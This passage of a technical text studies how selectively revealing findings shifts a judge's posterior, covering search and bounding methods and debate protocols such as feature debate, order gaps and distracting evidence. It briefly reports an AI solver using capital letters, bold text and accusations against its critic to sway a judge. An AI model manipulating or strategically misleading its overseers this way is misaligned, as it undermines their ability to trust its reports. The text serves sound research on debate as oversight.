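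This bound loosens as the number of undecided findings grows. A record of forty findings may be extremely improbable even if H is false, and the upper bound on the posterior then starts very close to 1. The analyst can tighten the bound by giving the advocate less information, for instance by letting the choice about T depend on G but not on H.

At one point in the search, J and R are shown, W is withheld, T is undecided and q is 0.799. If T is withheld, the states in which G is true contribute −0.0107 to F and those in which G is false contribute +0.0107. An advocate who knew G would show T when G is true, which multiplies the loss by 0.8, and withhold it when G is false, which preserves the gain. The bound is therefore −0.0086 + 0.0107 = 0.0021. Letting the choice depend on H would give 0.0070, and the true maximum is 0.

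The saving is larger when many findings lie behind G. If twenty findings depended on G alone, there would be about a million possible selections. For each value of G, an advocate who knew that value would do best by showing all twenty or none, so computing the bound requires comparing only those two options. Park and Darwiche obtained a related bound by changing the order of maximising and summing, and used it in an exact solver for marginal MAP.

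Credal networks have solvers of this type too. In *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities*, da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos (2003) use local search to find a good achievable value and a separate method to bound everything not yet explored. Their example network, X → Y ← Z, has only three nodes. Each variable has four values and each set of permitted distributions has four extreme members, which gives 4^18, or about 69 billion, combinations of extreme members. Earlier exact algorithms could not solve it, but the paper reports that branch and bound does so easily.

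### Using an integer programming solver

An analyst may be able to use a commercial integer programming solver instead of writing a search program. These solvers find the best values for a set of variables, some of which must be whole numbers, subject to linear constraints. They use branch and bound with many refinements.

The obstacle is that a posterior involves products, which are not linear. de Campos and Cozman (2007), in *Inference in Credal Networks Through Integer Programming*, remove them with a standard device. Suppose b must be 0 or 1 and x lies between 0 and 1. The product xb can be replaced by a new variable y with the constraints

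0 ≤ y ≤ b and x − 1 + b ≤ y ≤ x

The first pair forces y to be 0 when b is 0, and the second pair forces y to equal x when b is 1. De Campos and Cozman write the calculation of a posterior as a chain of sums in which every product contains at least one number from the network's own probability tables, so they can replace each product with linear constraints. In the advocate's problem, b can record whether a finding is withheld, so each finding needs only one whole-number variable. A budget of k adds the constraint that at least n − k of these variables equal 1.

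De Campos and Cozman tested the method on twenty random polytrees of three-valued variables, where 2U does not apply. Solving took 0.2 to 60 seconds for the ten networks with 50 nodes, and 0.5 seconds to 18 minutes for the ten with 100 nodes. Only 15 to 28 nodes in each network affected the answer. The programs were much larger for networks with loops. One version of Alarm, a medical monitoring network with 37 nodes, needed 161 whole-number variables and more than 34,000 others, which de Campos and Cozman considered too many for an exact solver. Solvers and computers have improved much since 2007, and the advocate's problem has fewer choices than these tests, in which every node's probabilities could vary. But the chain of sums still grows quickly in a densely connected network.

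If the solver runs out of time, it still provides a valid outer bound from the linear version of the program, which drops the whole-number requirement.

### The nearest implemented relative

Most Relevant Explanation (MRE) is the problem of choosing which unknown variables to mention, and with which values, to explain observed evidence. A mechanic might explain a car's symptoms by mentioning a flat battery but not the fuel pump. In both MRE and the advocate's problem, the solver chooses a subset and averages over whatever is left out, and the score is a ratio.

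Zhu and Yuan (2016), in *Exact Algorithms for MRE Inference*, introduced the first exact methods for it other than listing every possibility. The score of an explanation x for evidence e is the generalised Bayes factor:

P(e | x) / P(e | x is false)

This is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the explanation. In MRE the evidence is fixed and the explanation varies, whereas the advocate varies the evidence for a fixed hypothesis. An analyst could try to use an MRE solver by treating H as the evidence and the findings shown as the explanation. The score would then be the posterior on H given the selection, divided by the posterior given that at least one finding in the selection is false. This score can favour a selection that does not give the highest posterior. In the benchmark dispute, J alone scores 10.9 and the pair J and R scores 7.5, although the pair gives the judge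 a much higher posterior. The solver's objective would have to be replaced.

Its search strategy is easier to reuse. Zhu and Yuan divide the evidence into groups, each separated from the rest of the network by a small set of unknown variables. They precompute a table of the best result for each group, then multiply these results to get an upper bound. The bound can be too high because the best results for two groups may depend on different values of a variable they share. An improved version splits groups that are too large and averages over some of the unmentioned variables instead of choosing their best values.

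Zhu and Yuan tested the method on six networks for diagnosis and similar tasks. The easier tests had 12 variables to choose from, and the harder ones had between 15 and 22:

| Network | Nodes | Brute force, 12 variables | Improved bound, 12 variables | Improved bound, harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 37 | 1,700 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 63 minutes (20 variables) |
| Carpo | 61 | 66 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.13 minutes (15 variables) |
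| Hepar | 70 | 270 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 106 minutes (22 variables) |
| Insurance | 27 | 160,000 seconds | 73 seconds | 59 minutes (17 variables) |
| Emdec6h | 168 | 212 seconds | 13 seconds | 96 minutes (20 variables) |
| CPCS179 | 179 | 13,000 seconds | 377 seconds | 419 minutes (20 variables) |

The number of nodes in a network predicts difficulty poorly. Brute force took longest on Insurance, the smallest network, partly because its variables have more values on average. In a separate test with a limit of 800 minutes, the improved method solved Hepar with 25 variables but did not finish on Emdec6h or CPCS179 with 23 variables.

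According to Zhu and Yuan, brute force can solve MRE problems with at most 15 variables. Even if each variable has only two values, an explanation can include either value or leave the variable out, so there are 3^15, or about 14 million, possible explanations. An advocate choosing which of 24 findings to reveal has roughly as many options. The run times suggest that good bounds could let exact search handle much larger problems, but that the gain depends heavily on the network.

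Recent work has looked for better bounds on related problems. *Learning to Bound* (2026) adds a neural network to a branch-and-bound solver that finds the most probable values of all unobserved variables. The network estimates the upper bounds, and a calibration step is meant to make them valid in 95%, 99% or 99.9% of cases. A single invalid bound can make the search discard the best answer, so an advocate's search that relied on these estimates would no longer be exact. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) is more cautious and uses another representation of uncertainty to approximate the intervals on credal chains. Exact answers are available for these chains, so one can measure how much precision the approximation loses.

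### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on the size and structure of the largest group left after pruning. It also depends on whether a computer can calculate a single posterior exactly, since every method here relies on such calculations or similar sums.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Findings independent given a two-valued H | Sort them by likelihood ratio |
| Tree of two-valued variables | Use the fixed directions, or the tree algorithm if there is a budget |
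| At most about 25 findings in a group | List every selection |
| Many findings but a budget of three or four | List the selections within the budget |
| Larger polytree of two-valued variables | 2U |
| Larger group with loops, or with more than two values | Branch and bound, or an integer programming solver |
| Single posteriors too hard to calculate exactly | Approximate methods |

Enumeration is usually worth trying first for a group that mixes these features, because it is easy to program correctly and gives every posterior, including near-ties that a solver would leave out. A more complicated method should reproduce the enumerated extremes on a small part of the network before anyone uses it on the whole. When it returns a selection, the analyst can confirm the posterior by entering those findings into ordinary inference software. This check would catch an error in the reported value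 but not a better selection that the search had wrongly discarded, so the analyst should test the bounds separately on cases small enough to enumerate.

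## Approximate search and how to report its result

An exact search may not finish on a large group of findings that depend on one another in complicated ways. The analyst can then examine a small share of the selections and keep the best one. This often finds the true extreme, but the analyst usually can't tell from the search alone whether it has.

### Greedy search

Forward greedy search starts with nothing shown and keeps adding whichever finding raises the posterior most, until no addition raises it. In the benchmark dispute, it adds R to reach 0.600 and then J to reach 0.799, the true maximum. For thirty findings, it calculates at most 465 posteriors besides the prior, while checking every subset would require more than a billion.

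Forward search fails when findings help only in combination. Suppose H has a prior of 0.2 and U is the claim that a fair coin landed heads. The coin landed tails. V is a report that exactly one of H and U is true, from a source that is right 90% of the time. The coin's result alone is no evidence about H, and neither is V to a judge who does not know how the coin landed, so either finding alone leaves the posterior at 0.200. Together they amount to a 90% reliable report that H is true, which multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the posterior to 0.692. Forward search tests each finding separately, so it finds no gain and stops at once.

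Accepting additions that leave the posterior unchanged would solve this example, but not a slightly altered one. If the coin comes up tails with probability 0.45 when H is true and 0.5 when H is false, U alone lowers the posterior to 0.184 and V alone lowers it to 0.187, but the two together still give 0.669.

Backward deletion starts from the full record and repeatedly removes the finding whose removal raises the posterior most. It handles U and V correctly because it starts with both. But it can fail when the record also contains two exact copies of an adverse report with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The second copy adds nothing to the first, so the full record with the fair coin gives a posterior of 0.360. Removing one copy leaves the posterior unchanged, and removing U or V lowers it to 0.059. Backward deletion therefore stops at 0.360 and forward search stops at 0.200, while the maximum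 is 0.692.

Here too, accepting neutral moves would help with exact copies but not in general. Suppose that if H is true, two adverse statements either both appear, with probability 0.4, or are both absent, and that if H is false, they appear independently with probability 0.7 each. The pair has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.49, or 0.82, and either statement alone has a ratio of 0.57. Removing one statement therefore worsens the advocate's position, although removing both improves it.

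### Local and random search

Local search can add a finding, remove one, or swap a shown finding for a withheld one. At each step it makes the single change that most improves the selection, and it stops when no change improves it. Swaps matter most under a budget, because an advocate who has used every reveal cannot add a finding without dropping another.

A search can still stop at a local maximum, a selection that no single change improves. In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7, the pair 2 and 7 is a local maximum, because no single swap turns it into the best pair, 3 and 5. Restarting from random selections can help. Of the sixteen starting points, ten lead to the best pair and six to 2 and 7, so five random starts will all miss the best pair less than 1% of the time.

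Tabu search escapes in a more directed way, by always moving to the best neighbouring selection it has not yet visited, even if that selection is worse than the current one. From findings 2 and 7, it moves to findings 3 and 7, at 0.486, and then to findings 3 and 5.

Park and Darwiche found that a single pass through the network can score every change to one variable, with about as much computation as calculating one probability. For the advocate's problem, one pass with H true and another with H false would give the posterior after adding or removing any one finding. Swaps need further passes.

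At each step, Markov chain Monte Carlo search picks a finding at random and proposes to switch it between shown and withheld. It accepts any switch that raises the odds of H. If a switch would multiply the odds by some r below 1, the search accepts it with probability r^(1/t), where t is a setting called the temperature. Over a long run at a fixed temperature, the search visits each selection with a frequency proportional to that selection's posterior odds raised to the power 1/t. A low temperature therefore concentrates the visits on the best selections, but it also makes local maxima harder to leave. In the altered coin example, revealing U multiplies the odds by 0.9. The search accepts that switch with probability 0.9 at temperature 1, 0.35 at temperature 0.1, and about 1 in 38,000 at temperature 0.01.

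Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. Yuan, Lu and Druzdzel (2012) used it for marginal MAP in *Annealed MAP* and solved many problems that earlier methods could not. The result depends on the cooling schedule, and *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation by Search in Probabilistic Programs* (2015) warns that the search may still end in a local maximum.

### How often these searches succeed

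The most useful tests concern Most Relevant Explanation. Zhu and Yuan used their exact solver to check how often tabu search found the true optimum. They ran 100 cases per network at each level of difficulty:

| Network | 12 variables, 400 steps | 12 variables, 6,400 steps | 15–22 variables, 12,800 steps | 15–22 variables, 51,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 72 | 92 | 60 | 60 |
| Carpo | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
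| Hepar | 81 | 93 | 63 | 72 |
| Insurance | 73 | 81 | 76 | 76 |
| Emdec6h | 95 | 95 | 86 | 86 |
| CPCS179 | 90 | 90 | 82 | 82 |

Longer runs helped only on some networks. In the harder tests, taking four times as many steps found more optima only on Hepar. If the answer stops changing as the search continues, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is optimal. Tabu search was also sometimes slower than the exact solver. On Alarm with 12 variables, the 6,400-step search took 17.3 seconds and missed eight optima, while the exact solver took 2.6 seconds. Network size predicted accuracy poorly too. *An Exact Algorithm for Solving Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Zhu and Yuan, 2015) reports that tabu search solved every case on Tcc4g, a network of 105 nodes.

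Beam search extends each of several selections by every possible addition, keeps the best few hundred results and repeats. The results it keeps often come from only a few parent selections and resemble one another, so *Hierarchical Beam Search for Solving Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Zhu and Yuan, 2015) limits how many successors each parent can contribute. With 320 results kept and at most two successors per parent, this method matched the best known answer in 926 to 1,000 of the 1,000 cases run on each of six networks. Tabu search matched it in 868 to 993 cases and forward search in 888 to 957. The best known answer was the best that any tested method had found, so these figures may overstate the true success rates.

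The method is fast partly because it skips any variable that brings no immediate improvement when added. This pruning cut running times about tenfold on the larger networks, usually with no loss of accuracy. By design, it also skips variables that help only in combination, so a similar rule in an advocate's search would discard both U and V.

The starting point can matter more than the search method. Park and Darwiche tested marginal MAP on 1,000 random networks in which the table of every node with parents contained only zeros and ones. Tabu search solved 181 of them from a random start and all 1,000 from the most probable complete state of affairs. Random restarts never improved on the first peak that hill climbing reached, although a better peak was often only two or three moves away. For the advocate's problem, the end points of forward search and backward deletion are natural places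 to start a tabu search.

### A grid for rival hypotheses

None of these searches gives a bound on how far its answer can fall below the maximum. An analyst can get such a bound, for example, when the number of rival hypotheses is small and fixed and the findings are independent given which hypothesis is true. Finding the exact maximum in this setting is NP-hard even with three hypotheses.

Let B be the hypothesis the advocate argues for, with m rivals. For each rival, every finding has a likelihood ratio that compares that rival with B. The logarithms of these ratios add up over the findings shown, so m sums describe a selection completely. They place it at a point in a space with m dimensions, and the posterior on B depends only on that point. Selections at nearly the same point are nearly interchangeable, and an analyst can exploit this as follows:

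1. Divide the space into cells with sides of length δ, and start a list containing only the empty selection.
2. Take the findings one at a time. For each selection on the list, add a second version that also includes the new finding.
3. Wherever several selections fall in the same cell, keep one and delete the others.
4. After the last finding, calculate the posterior for every selection left on the list, and report the highest and the lowest.

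When the analyst deletes a selection, the one kept in its place differs from it by at most δ in each dimension. Later findings shift both by the same amount, so this difference does not grow, but each new finding can lead to another replacement, which can add up to δ more. After n findings, the list contains a selection within nδ of the best one in every dimension, and its odds are within a factor of e^(nδ) of the highest. A change of x in the log odds moves a probability by at most x/4, so the error in the posterior is at most nδ/4. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the analyst sets δ = 4ε/n.

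If L is the largest log likelihood ratio in either direction, each dimension has about n²L/(4ε) cells. The list never holds more than about (n²L/(4ε))^m selections, and the procedure takes about 2n times that many steps. For a fixed number of rivals, the number of steps is polynomial in n and 1/ε.

In the example with 2, 3, 5 and 7, each finding favours A over B by the same factor as it favours B over C. The points therefore lie on a single line, so the logarithm of the product determines the cell. Cells 0.2 wide guarantee an error of at most 0.2. Some selections share a cell, for example those with products 5 and 6, or 14 and 15. If the analyst keeps only the first selection found in each cell, 13 of the 16 remain, including the best one. Keeping 14 instead of 15 would have added an error of only 0.0006, far below the guaranteed limit.

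The savings appear with more findings. With forty numbers, none above 10, and an allowed error of 0.01, the list holds at most about 92,000 selections, while a full enumeration has more than a trillion. If the findings did not lie on a line, the limit for two rivals would be the square of 92,000, about 8.5 billion, so the guarantee can take a lot of computation. Finding the exact maximum would take even more, because the target can be so large that only extremely small cells would separate the best selection from the runner-up.

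### Networks of small treewidth

A similar scheme works when findings depend on one another, if the network is close enough to a tree. The usual measure of closeness is treewidth, which comes from a standard method of calculating probabilities. The method removes variables one at a time, multiplying together all the tables that mention a variable and then summing over that variable's values. The treewidth is one less than the number of variables in the largest table this produces when the variables are removed in the best possible order. A tree has a treewidth of 1 however many nodes it has. The benchmark network has a treewidth of 2, because the table for J involves J, H and G.

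*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) applies the idea to credal networks. The algorithm removes variables in the same way, but for each combination of permitted probabilities it stores two tables, one for H true and one for H false. If every entry in one pair of tables falls in the same logarithmic cell as the matching entry in another pair, it keeps only one pair. With cells of ratio 1 + ε/(4n), where n is the number of variables, it returns a combination whose posterior is at least the maximum divided by 1 + ε. The running time is polynomial in the size of the input and in 1/ε, as long as the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits.

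The advocate's problem fits this scheme well because a single choice in the scheme can select a whole probability table. The report node attached to each finding therefore needs only two tables, one for revealing the finding and one for withholding it. Adding these nodes to a connected network does not increase its treewidth. The scheme does not contradict the proof that good approximation is hard in general, because the treewidth of the networks in that proof can grow with the formula.

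In practice, the approximation improved little on Mauá and colleagues' exact version, which discards a stored pair only when another is at least as good in every entry. On a set of 60 networks with loops and 20 two-valued variables, the exact version solved 95% within 12 hours, with a median time of 113 seconds. The approximate version with ε = 0.1 solved 96%, with a median time of 95 seconds. Integer programming solved 46%, although Mauá and colleagues suspect that numerical problems lowered that figure. The theoretical limit on the number of stored pairs is also very large, because its exponent is more than twice the number of entries in the largest stored table.

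### Inside and outside bounds

Any selection that a search finds is one the advocate could make, so its posterior lies inside the reachable interval. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, call a range built from such values an inner approximation. They study causal questions whose answers the data can narrow only to an interval, and they run an algorithm many times from different starting points. Each run gives a value inside the true interval, and the lowest and highest values form the inner approximation.

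The spread of the runs' results can suggest how much is missing. *Causal Expectation-Maximisation* (2020) calculates that 20 runs give 95% credibility if the analyst allows an error of up to 17% at each end. However, *Bounding Counterfactuals under Selection Bias* (2022) derives its version of this calculation by assuming that the runs' results are uniformly distributed. Searches for the best selection tend to violate that assumption because many of them end at the same local maxima. In the coin example, twenty forward searches from an empty selection would all return 0.200, although the maximum is 0.692.

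A failed search therefore does not prove that no better selection exists. In the networks built from SAT, a search could return 0 after millions of attempts and still have missed a selection that gives at least 3/4. Showing that no advocate can push the judge past some point requires a bound from outside the interval. An analyst can get one from a relaxation, which gives the advocate more freedom than the rules allow, as in branch and bound, or from a scheme with a guarantee. For example, if the grid method finds 0.60 with an allowed error of 0.05, the true maximum is at most 0.65.

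In the benchmark dispute, letting the advocate's choices depend on H itself gives outside bounds of 0.010 and 0.931 before any branching. If a search has found selections at 0.059 and 0.799, the analyst can report:

| Quantity | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Highest posterior | 0.799 (found) | 0.931 (relaxation) |
| Lowest posterior | 0.010 (relaxation) | 0.059 (found) |
| Width | 0.740 | 0.921 |

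Suppose a ruling against the developer requires a posterior above 0.9. The analyst cannot tell from the report whether an advocate could obtain that ruling, because 0.9 lies between the posterior from the best selection found and the outside bound. Once branch and bound has settled W and R, the outside bound falls to 0.867, and the analyst can say that no selection of these findings would produce the ruling. If the ruling required only 0.75, the selection already found would be enough to obtain it, and no outside bound would be needed. Both conclusions hold only for the judge's network and the list of findings used in the calculation.

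The gap between the upper bound and the best score found so far can stay wide for most of a search. Zhu and Yuan tracked both in one typical case on each of three networks. The bound dropped sharply at the start on Hepar, only near the end on Emdec6h, and at both points on CPCS179. An analyst who runs out of time should therefore report the current bound instead of guessing how much further it would have fallen. Work on related problems often develops both kinds of method. For example, *Credal Marginal MAP* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2023) used local search alongside mini-bucket partitioning, which splits calculations that are too large into smaller ones.

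Inside bounds need extra care if the analyst cannot calculate each posterior exactly. Park and Darwiche handled such networks by passing messages between nodes, as on a polytree, until the messages settled. The resulting scores were good enough to guide a search, but they are not exact in a network with loops, so they cannot serve as bounds. Simulation has a measurable error, but picking the highest of many noisy estimates favours those that came out too high. If a thousand selections all had a true posterior of 0.5 and the analyst estimated each from 220 independent draws, the highest estimate would typically be about 0.61. The analyst should estimate the winning selection again from fresh draws and report the new estimate with its margin of error.

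## Two advocates revealing findings in turn

The methods so far assume that one advocate selects all the findings the judge sees. In a debate, an opponent also reveals findings, and the judge updates on everything either side shows. In the benchmark dispute, the advocate for H can reach a posterior of 0.799 by showing the jump in the score (J) and the word-for-word completions (R), but only if the opponent never reveals that the score holds on fresh questions (W).

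### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey study a simple model of such a contest, which they call feature debate. The world consists of features with values between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function f of those features, such as the probability of H given all of them. The debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters know every feature, and each announces an answer between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
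2. A random draw decides who argues first.
3. The debaters take turns revealing the true value of one feature, without repeats, until each has revealed N.
4. The judge takes the 2N features at face value and reports the expected value of f.
5. Each debater is rewarded for the distance between the report and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between the report and their own.

The model leaves out lies about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it.

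One debater's gain is the other's loss, so the debater with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's report and the other tries to lower it. Let L be the report under best play when the debater who wants a high report moves first:

L = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over i₂ₙ₋₁, min over i₂ₙ of the judge's report

Let U be the report when the other debater moves first, which swaps every max and min. The order gap is U − L.

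U is never below L, so a debater never does worse by moving second. To prove this for N = 1, let i be the best first move for the debater who wants a high report, and k the best first move for the other. If i and k differ, the report after both are shown is at least L, because L is the lowest report that can follow i, and at most U, because U is the highest that can follow k. If i and k are the same feature, L is the lowest report on any pair that includes it and U is the highest. Applying this argument to two moves at a time extends the result to longer debates. The proof assumes that the judge ignores the order in which features appear. Kovařík and Carey note that with human judges, first impressions could give the advantage to whoever speaks first.

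Their central lemma is that the best answers to announce are exactly those between L and U. Since the order is random, the judge is equally likely to report L or U. An answer between them is (U − L)/2 away from the report on average, and an answer outside is further away. Since all answers in the interval are equally good for the debaters, the error can be as large as the distance from the truth to whichever of L and U is farther from it.

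If the order gap is δ, at least one end is δ/2 or more from the truth. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking whether reversing the order changes the debaters' rewards a lot. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A small gap is much less informative, because both orders can give the same wrong verdict.

### How long a debate has to be

A debate always reaches the truth if f depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If f depends on N + 1 features, the debate may not reach the truth, and Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which it can go badly wrong.

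On an unfair question, one side needs a much longer argument than the other. Suppose H is true exactly when ten conditions all hold. Each has a prior probability of 0.01, and all ten hold. An honest debater with nine reveals can raise the judge's probability of H only to 0.01, while the opponent reveals irrelevant features. The order gap is zero and the error is 0.99. In Kovařík and Carey's example, the decisive values have a prior probability of zero and the error is 1.

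In an unstable debate, the verdict stays unsettled until the end. Let H be the claim that an odd number of ten features equal 1. If the features are fair coins, the judge stays at 0.5, with an error of 0.5 in every world, until all ten are known. Suppose instead that each feature has only a 0.01 chance of being 1, and all ten are 1, so H is false. The judge then becomes confident but keeps changing sides. The probability of H starts at 0.091 and moves to 0.917, 0.075 and 0.934 with the first three reveals. When each debater has one turn and may pass, the verdict is 0.091 if the debater for H moves first and 0.917 if they move second.

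The dishonest debater can use distracting evidence to waste the honest debater's turns. Kovařík and Carey add to the question an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, which at first don't affect the judge's expectation. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the expectation drops to 0 and stays there until the honest debater reveals the fix. If each fix takes three features to explain, four problems use up twelve of the honest debater's turns.

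A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), restricts the arguments that debaters may rely on. One debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The other either disputes a sub-claim or objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim holds if most papers in a field support it, and the first debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of the papers must be misreported, so checking a random paper from those reported as supportive exposes a false report with probability at least 1/4. If the first debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the result, and the second debater wins by objecting. The same objection applies to an argument that depends on ten conditions all holding, or on whether a count is odd. The first debater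 then needs a less fragile argument for the same claim, and some claims may not have one.

Kovařík and Carey also consider debates in which debaters reveal only one binary digit of a feature per turn. If f can vary by at most 1 and each successive feature matters at most half as much as the one before, they prove that the error is at most 0.19 after each debater has taken ten turns, and at most 0.006 after 55 turns each. So debaters can get close to the truth without revealing any feature completely.

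### Independent evidence and what remains unsaid

If the findings are independent given H, each advocate shows the N strongest findings on their own side, whoever starts. Kovařík and Carey prove that there is then no order gap, and that the error depends only on what is left in each side's pile:

log odds on the full record − log odds at the verdict = strength left for H − strength left against H

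The earlier example has a prior of 0.2 and findings with likelihood ratios of 6, 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25. If each advocate gets one turn, they reveal the findings with ratios of 6 and 0.25, and the judge's posterior is 0.273. The three unseen findings would multiply the odds by 3 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 and raise the posterior to the total-evidence value of 0.458. With two turns each, the judge reaches 0.360. With three turns each, the judge reaches the total-evidence posterior, provided an advocate with nothing useful left may pass.

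Extra turns can move the verdict further from the one the full record would give. Suppose H has two findings in its favour, each with a ratio of 4, and three against it, with ratios of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The full record leaves the prior of 0.2 unchanged. One turn each also gives 0.200, because the strongest findings cancel, but two turns each give 0.333. The verdict doesn't return to 0.200 until the third turn.

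The findings shown can also put a limit on how far the verdict is from the one the full record would give. If both advocates have shown their strongest findings, no unseen finding is stronger than the weakest one shown for the same side. Suppose there are twelve findings and each advocate has shown four, the weakest multiplying the odds by 1.2 on one side and dividing them by 1.3 on the other. The four unseen findings can then change the odds by a factor of at most 1.3⁴, or about 2.9. If both advocates show their strongest findings first, the judge can also stop early, once the losing side's remaining turns could no longer change the winner.

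A judge who sets the rules in advance can also try to measure how much evidence each advocate holds but has not revealed. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats a debate as a mechanism for extracting information from two informed debaters. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who asks two economists for four historical examples each on whether minimum wage increases are associated with higher productivity. One economist has 32 supporting examples to choose from and the other has 8, so both can easily produce four.

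In one method they analyse, the judge announces a random ranking of the possible submissions and favours whichever economist submits the higher-ranked one. An economist with 32 supporting examples can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, while one with 8 can do so in only 70, so the economist with more support wins about 99.8% of the time. A face-value judge could not use this method, because it relies on how many examples each side had to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether a given debate has an error-free rule is NP-complete.

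### When either side can reveal everything

Suppose both advocates know all the findings and each has enough turns to reveal every one. By revealing them all, the advocate for H can guarantee a posterior of at least P(H | e), the posterior given the total evidence, and the opponent can likewise guarantee at most P(H | e). Best play therefore ends at P(H | e), whoever starts. In the benchmark dispute that posterior is 0.358, although a single advocate could bring the judge's posterior as low as 0.059 or as high as 0.799. The result holds however wide the reachable interval is. The advocates may leave some findings unrevealed if the posterior is still P(H | e).

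Both advocates need this ability. If the advocate for H has unlimited turns and the opponent has only one, at the end, the verdict in the dispute is 0.498, because the opponent can show only one of W and the rise on other tests (T). Both advocates must also know the same findings. If only the advocate for H knows about W, that advocate will never mention it, and the verdict is 0.690 however long the debate lasts.

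Economists have studied the same question for parties who supply verifiable information. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing parties. For an unsophisticated decision-maker, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the condition for full revelation as requiring that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Two advocates with opposite aims meet this condition, because any verdict that differs from the total-evidence posterior is worse for one of them than full disclosure.

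Competition can reduce disclosure when the competitors are not directly opposed. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies can each disclose only how well their own drug works. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company discloses, each sells to 25% of consumers, and if both do, each sells to 34%. But a company that discloses alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither discloses. If each could also disclose how well its rival's drug works, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

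Gentzkow and Kamenica also warn that when parties speak in turn, they may all stay silent for fear of how others would respond to a disclosure. With two directly opposed advocates and enough turns, this silence cannot reduce accuracy, because whichever advocate it harmed would reveal everything.

An opposing advocate does not correct the judge's own beliefs. Even after full disclosure, the judge in the earlier example, who never considered that the model might simply be better, would end at 0.771 instead of 0.358. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes a disagreement over whether competition can overcome a jury's bias. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) found that a naive jury with a biased prior still reached an accurate estimate in their numerical examples. Farmer and Pecorino (2000) changed how the bias entered the jury's estimate and found that competing evidence could make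 it worse.

### Short debates and the order gap

With a limited number of turns, the verdict depends on which findings the advocates can afford to show. From here on, an advocate may pass, and a pass uses up the turn. If the advocate for H moves first in the benchmark dispute and each side has one turn, the possible openings are:

| Opening by the advocate for H | Opponent's best reply | Verdict |
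|---|---|---|
| R | W | 0.273 |
| J | W | 0.142 |
| T | W | 0.059 |
| W | Pass | 0.059 |
| Pass | W | 0.059 |

The advocate opens with R and the opponent answers with W, which gives a verdict of 0.273. The verdict is the same if the opponent moves first, because the same two findings are revealed. It is below the total-evidence posterior because neither side has revealed J or T, which together multiply the odds by 1.49.

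Two turns each are enough to correct this. The advocates reveal R, W, J and T in that order, and the posterior after each is 0.600, 0.273, 0.498 and 0.358. The advocate for H reveals J knowing that T will follow, because J and T together still favour H. The verdict is again the same if the opponent starts.

An order gap appears if the dispute has two independent copies of the J–T structure and no R or W. Suppose a model's scores jumped on two tests in unrelated subjects, and H is the claim that the model saw the questions for both. The innocent explanation for each jump is that the model improved in that subject. T₁ and T₂ are the findings that scores rose on other tests in the first and second subjects, respectively. The probabilities are the same as before, and each advocate has one turn.

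If the advocate for H moves first and shows J₁, the opponent answers with T₁, and the verdict is 0.271. If the opponent moves first, there is no jump to explain away yet. Showing T₁ in advance does not help, because the advocate for H then shows J₂ and reaches 0.398. The order gap is 0.127. The total-evidence posterior is 0.356, so the verdict is too low when the advocate for H moves first and too high when the opponent does. With only one copy there would be no gap, because the opponent could show T first and explain away the only available jump in advance.

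If both advocates chose at the same time, the opponent would have to guess which jump to answer. Each would do best to pick a test at random, and the average verdict would be 0.335. Choosing simultaneously removes the advantage of moving second, but each verdict is still either 0.271 or 0.398.

With more copies, the gap can persist through a long debate. For five copies, best play gives:

| Turns each | Advocate for H moves first | Advocate for H moves second |
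|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.451 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.645 | 0.645 |

When the advocate for H moves second, the opponent's first turn comes before any jump has been shown, so one jump goes unanswered. Moving second therefore multiplies the odds by an extra 1.78 in any debate of fewer than five turns each. With five turns each, the advocate for H runs out of fresh jumps and has to show the one that the opponent answered in advance.

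*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports experiments in which sequential debate also favoured the second debater. The debaters exchanged arguments in ordinary language, so the advantage could come from tailoring replies to the opponent's arguments or from having the last word.

The value of an extra turn also seems to depend on the judge. Kenton and colleagues compared a solver's answer alone, an answer followed by a critique, and an answer followed by a critique and the solver's reply. With a weakened judge, the reply raised accuracy nearly to the level a standard judge reached without the reply. With the standard judge, the reply showed no advantage in preliminary tests. The solver also used capital letters, bold text and accusations against the critic in its reply, none of which would affect a judge who conditions only on findings.

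### Calculating the verdict under best play

An analyst could work out a debate by following every possible sequence of moves, but many sequences lead to the same place. The judge's posterior depends on which findings have been shown and not on who showed them or when. It is therefore enough to solve each combination of a revealed set S and a number of remaining turns t once:

1. If t is 0, the value of S is the posterior P(H | e_S).
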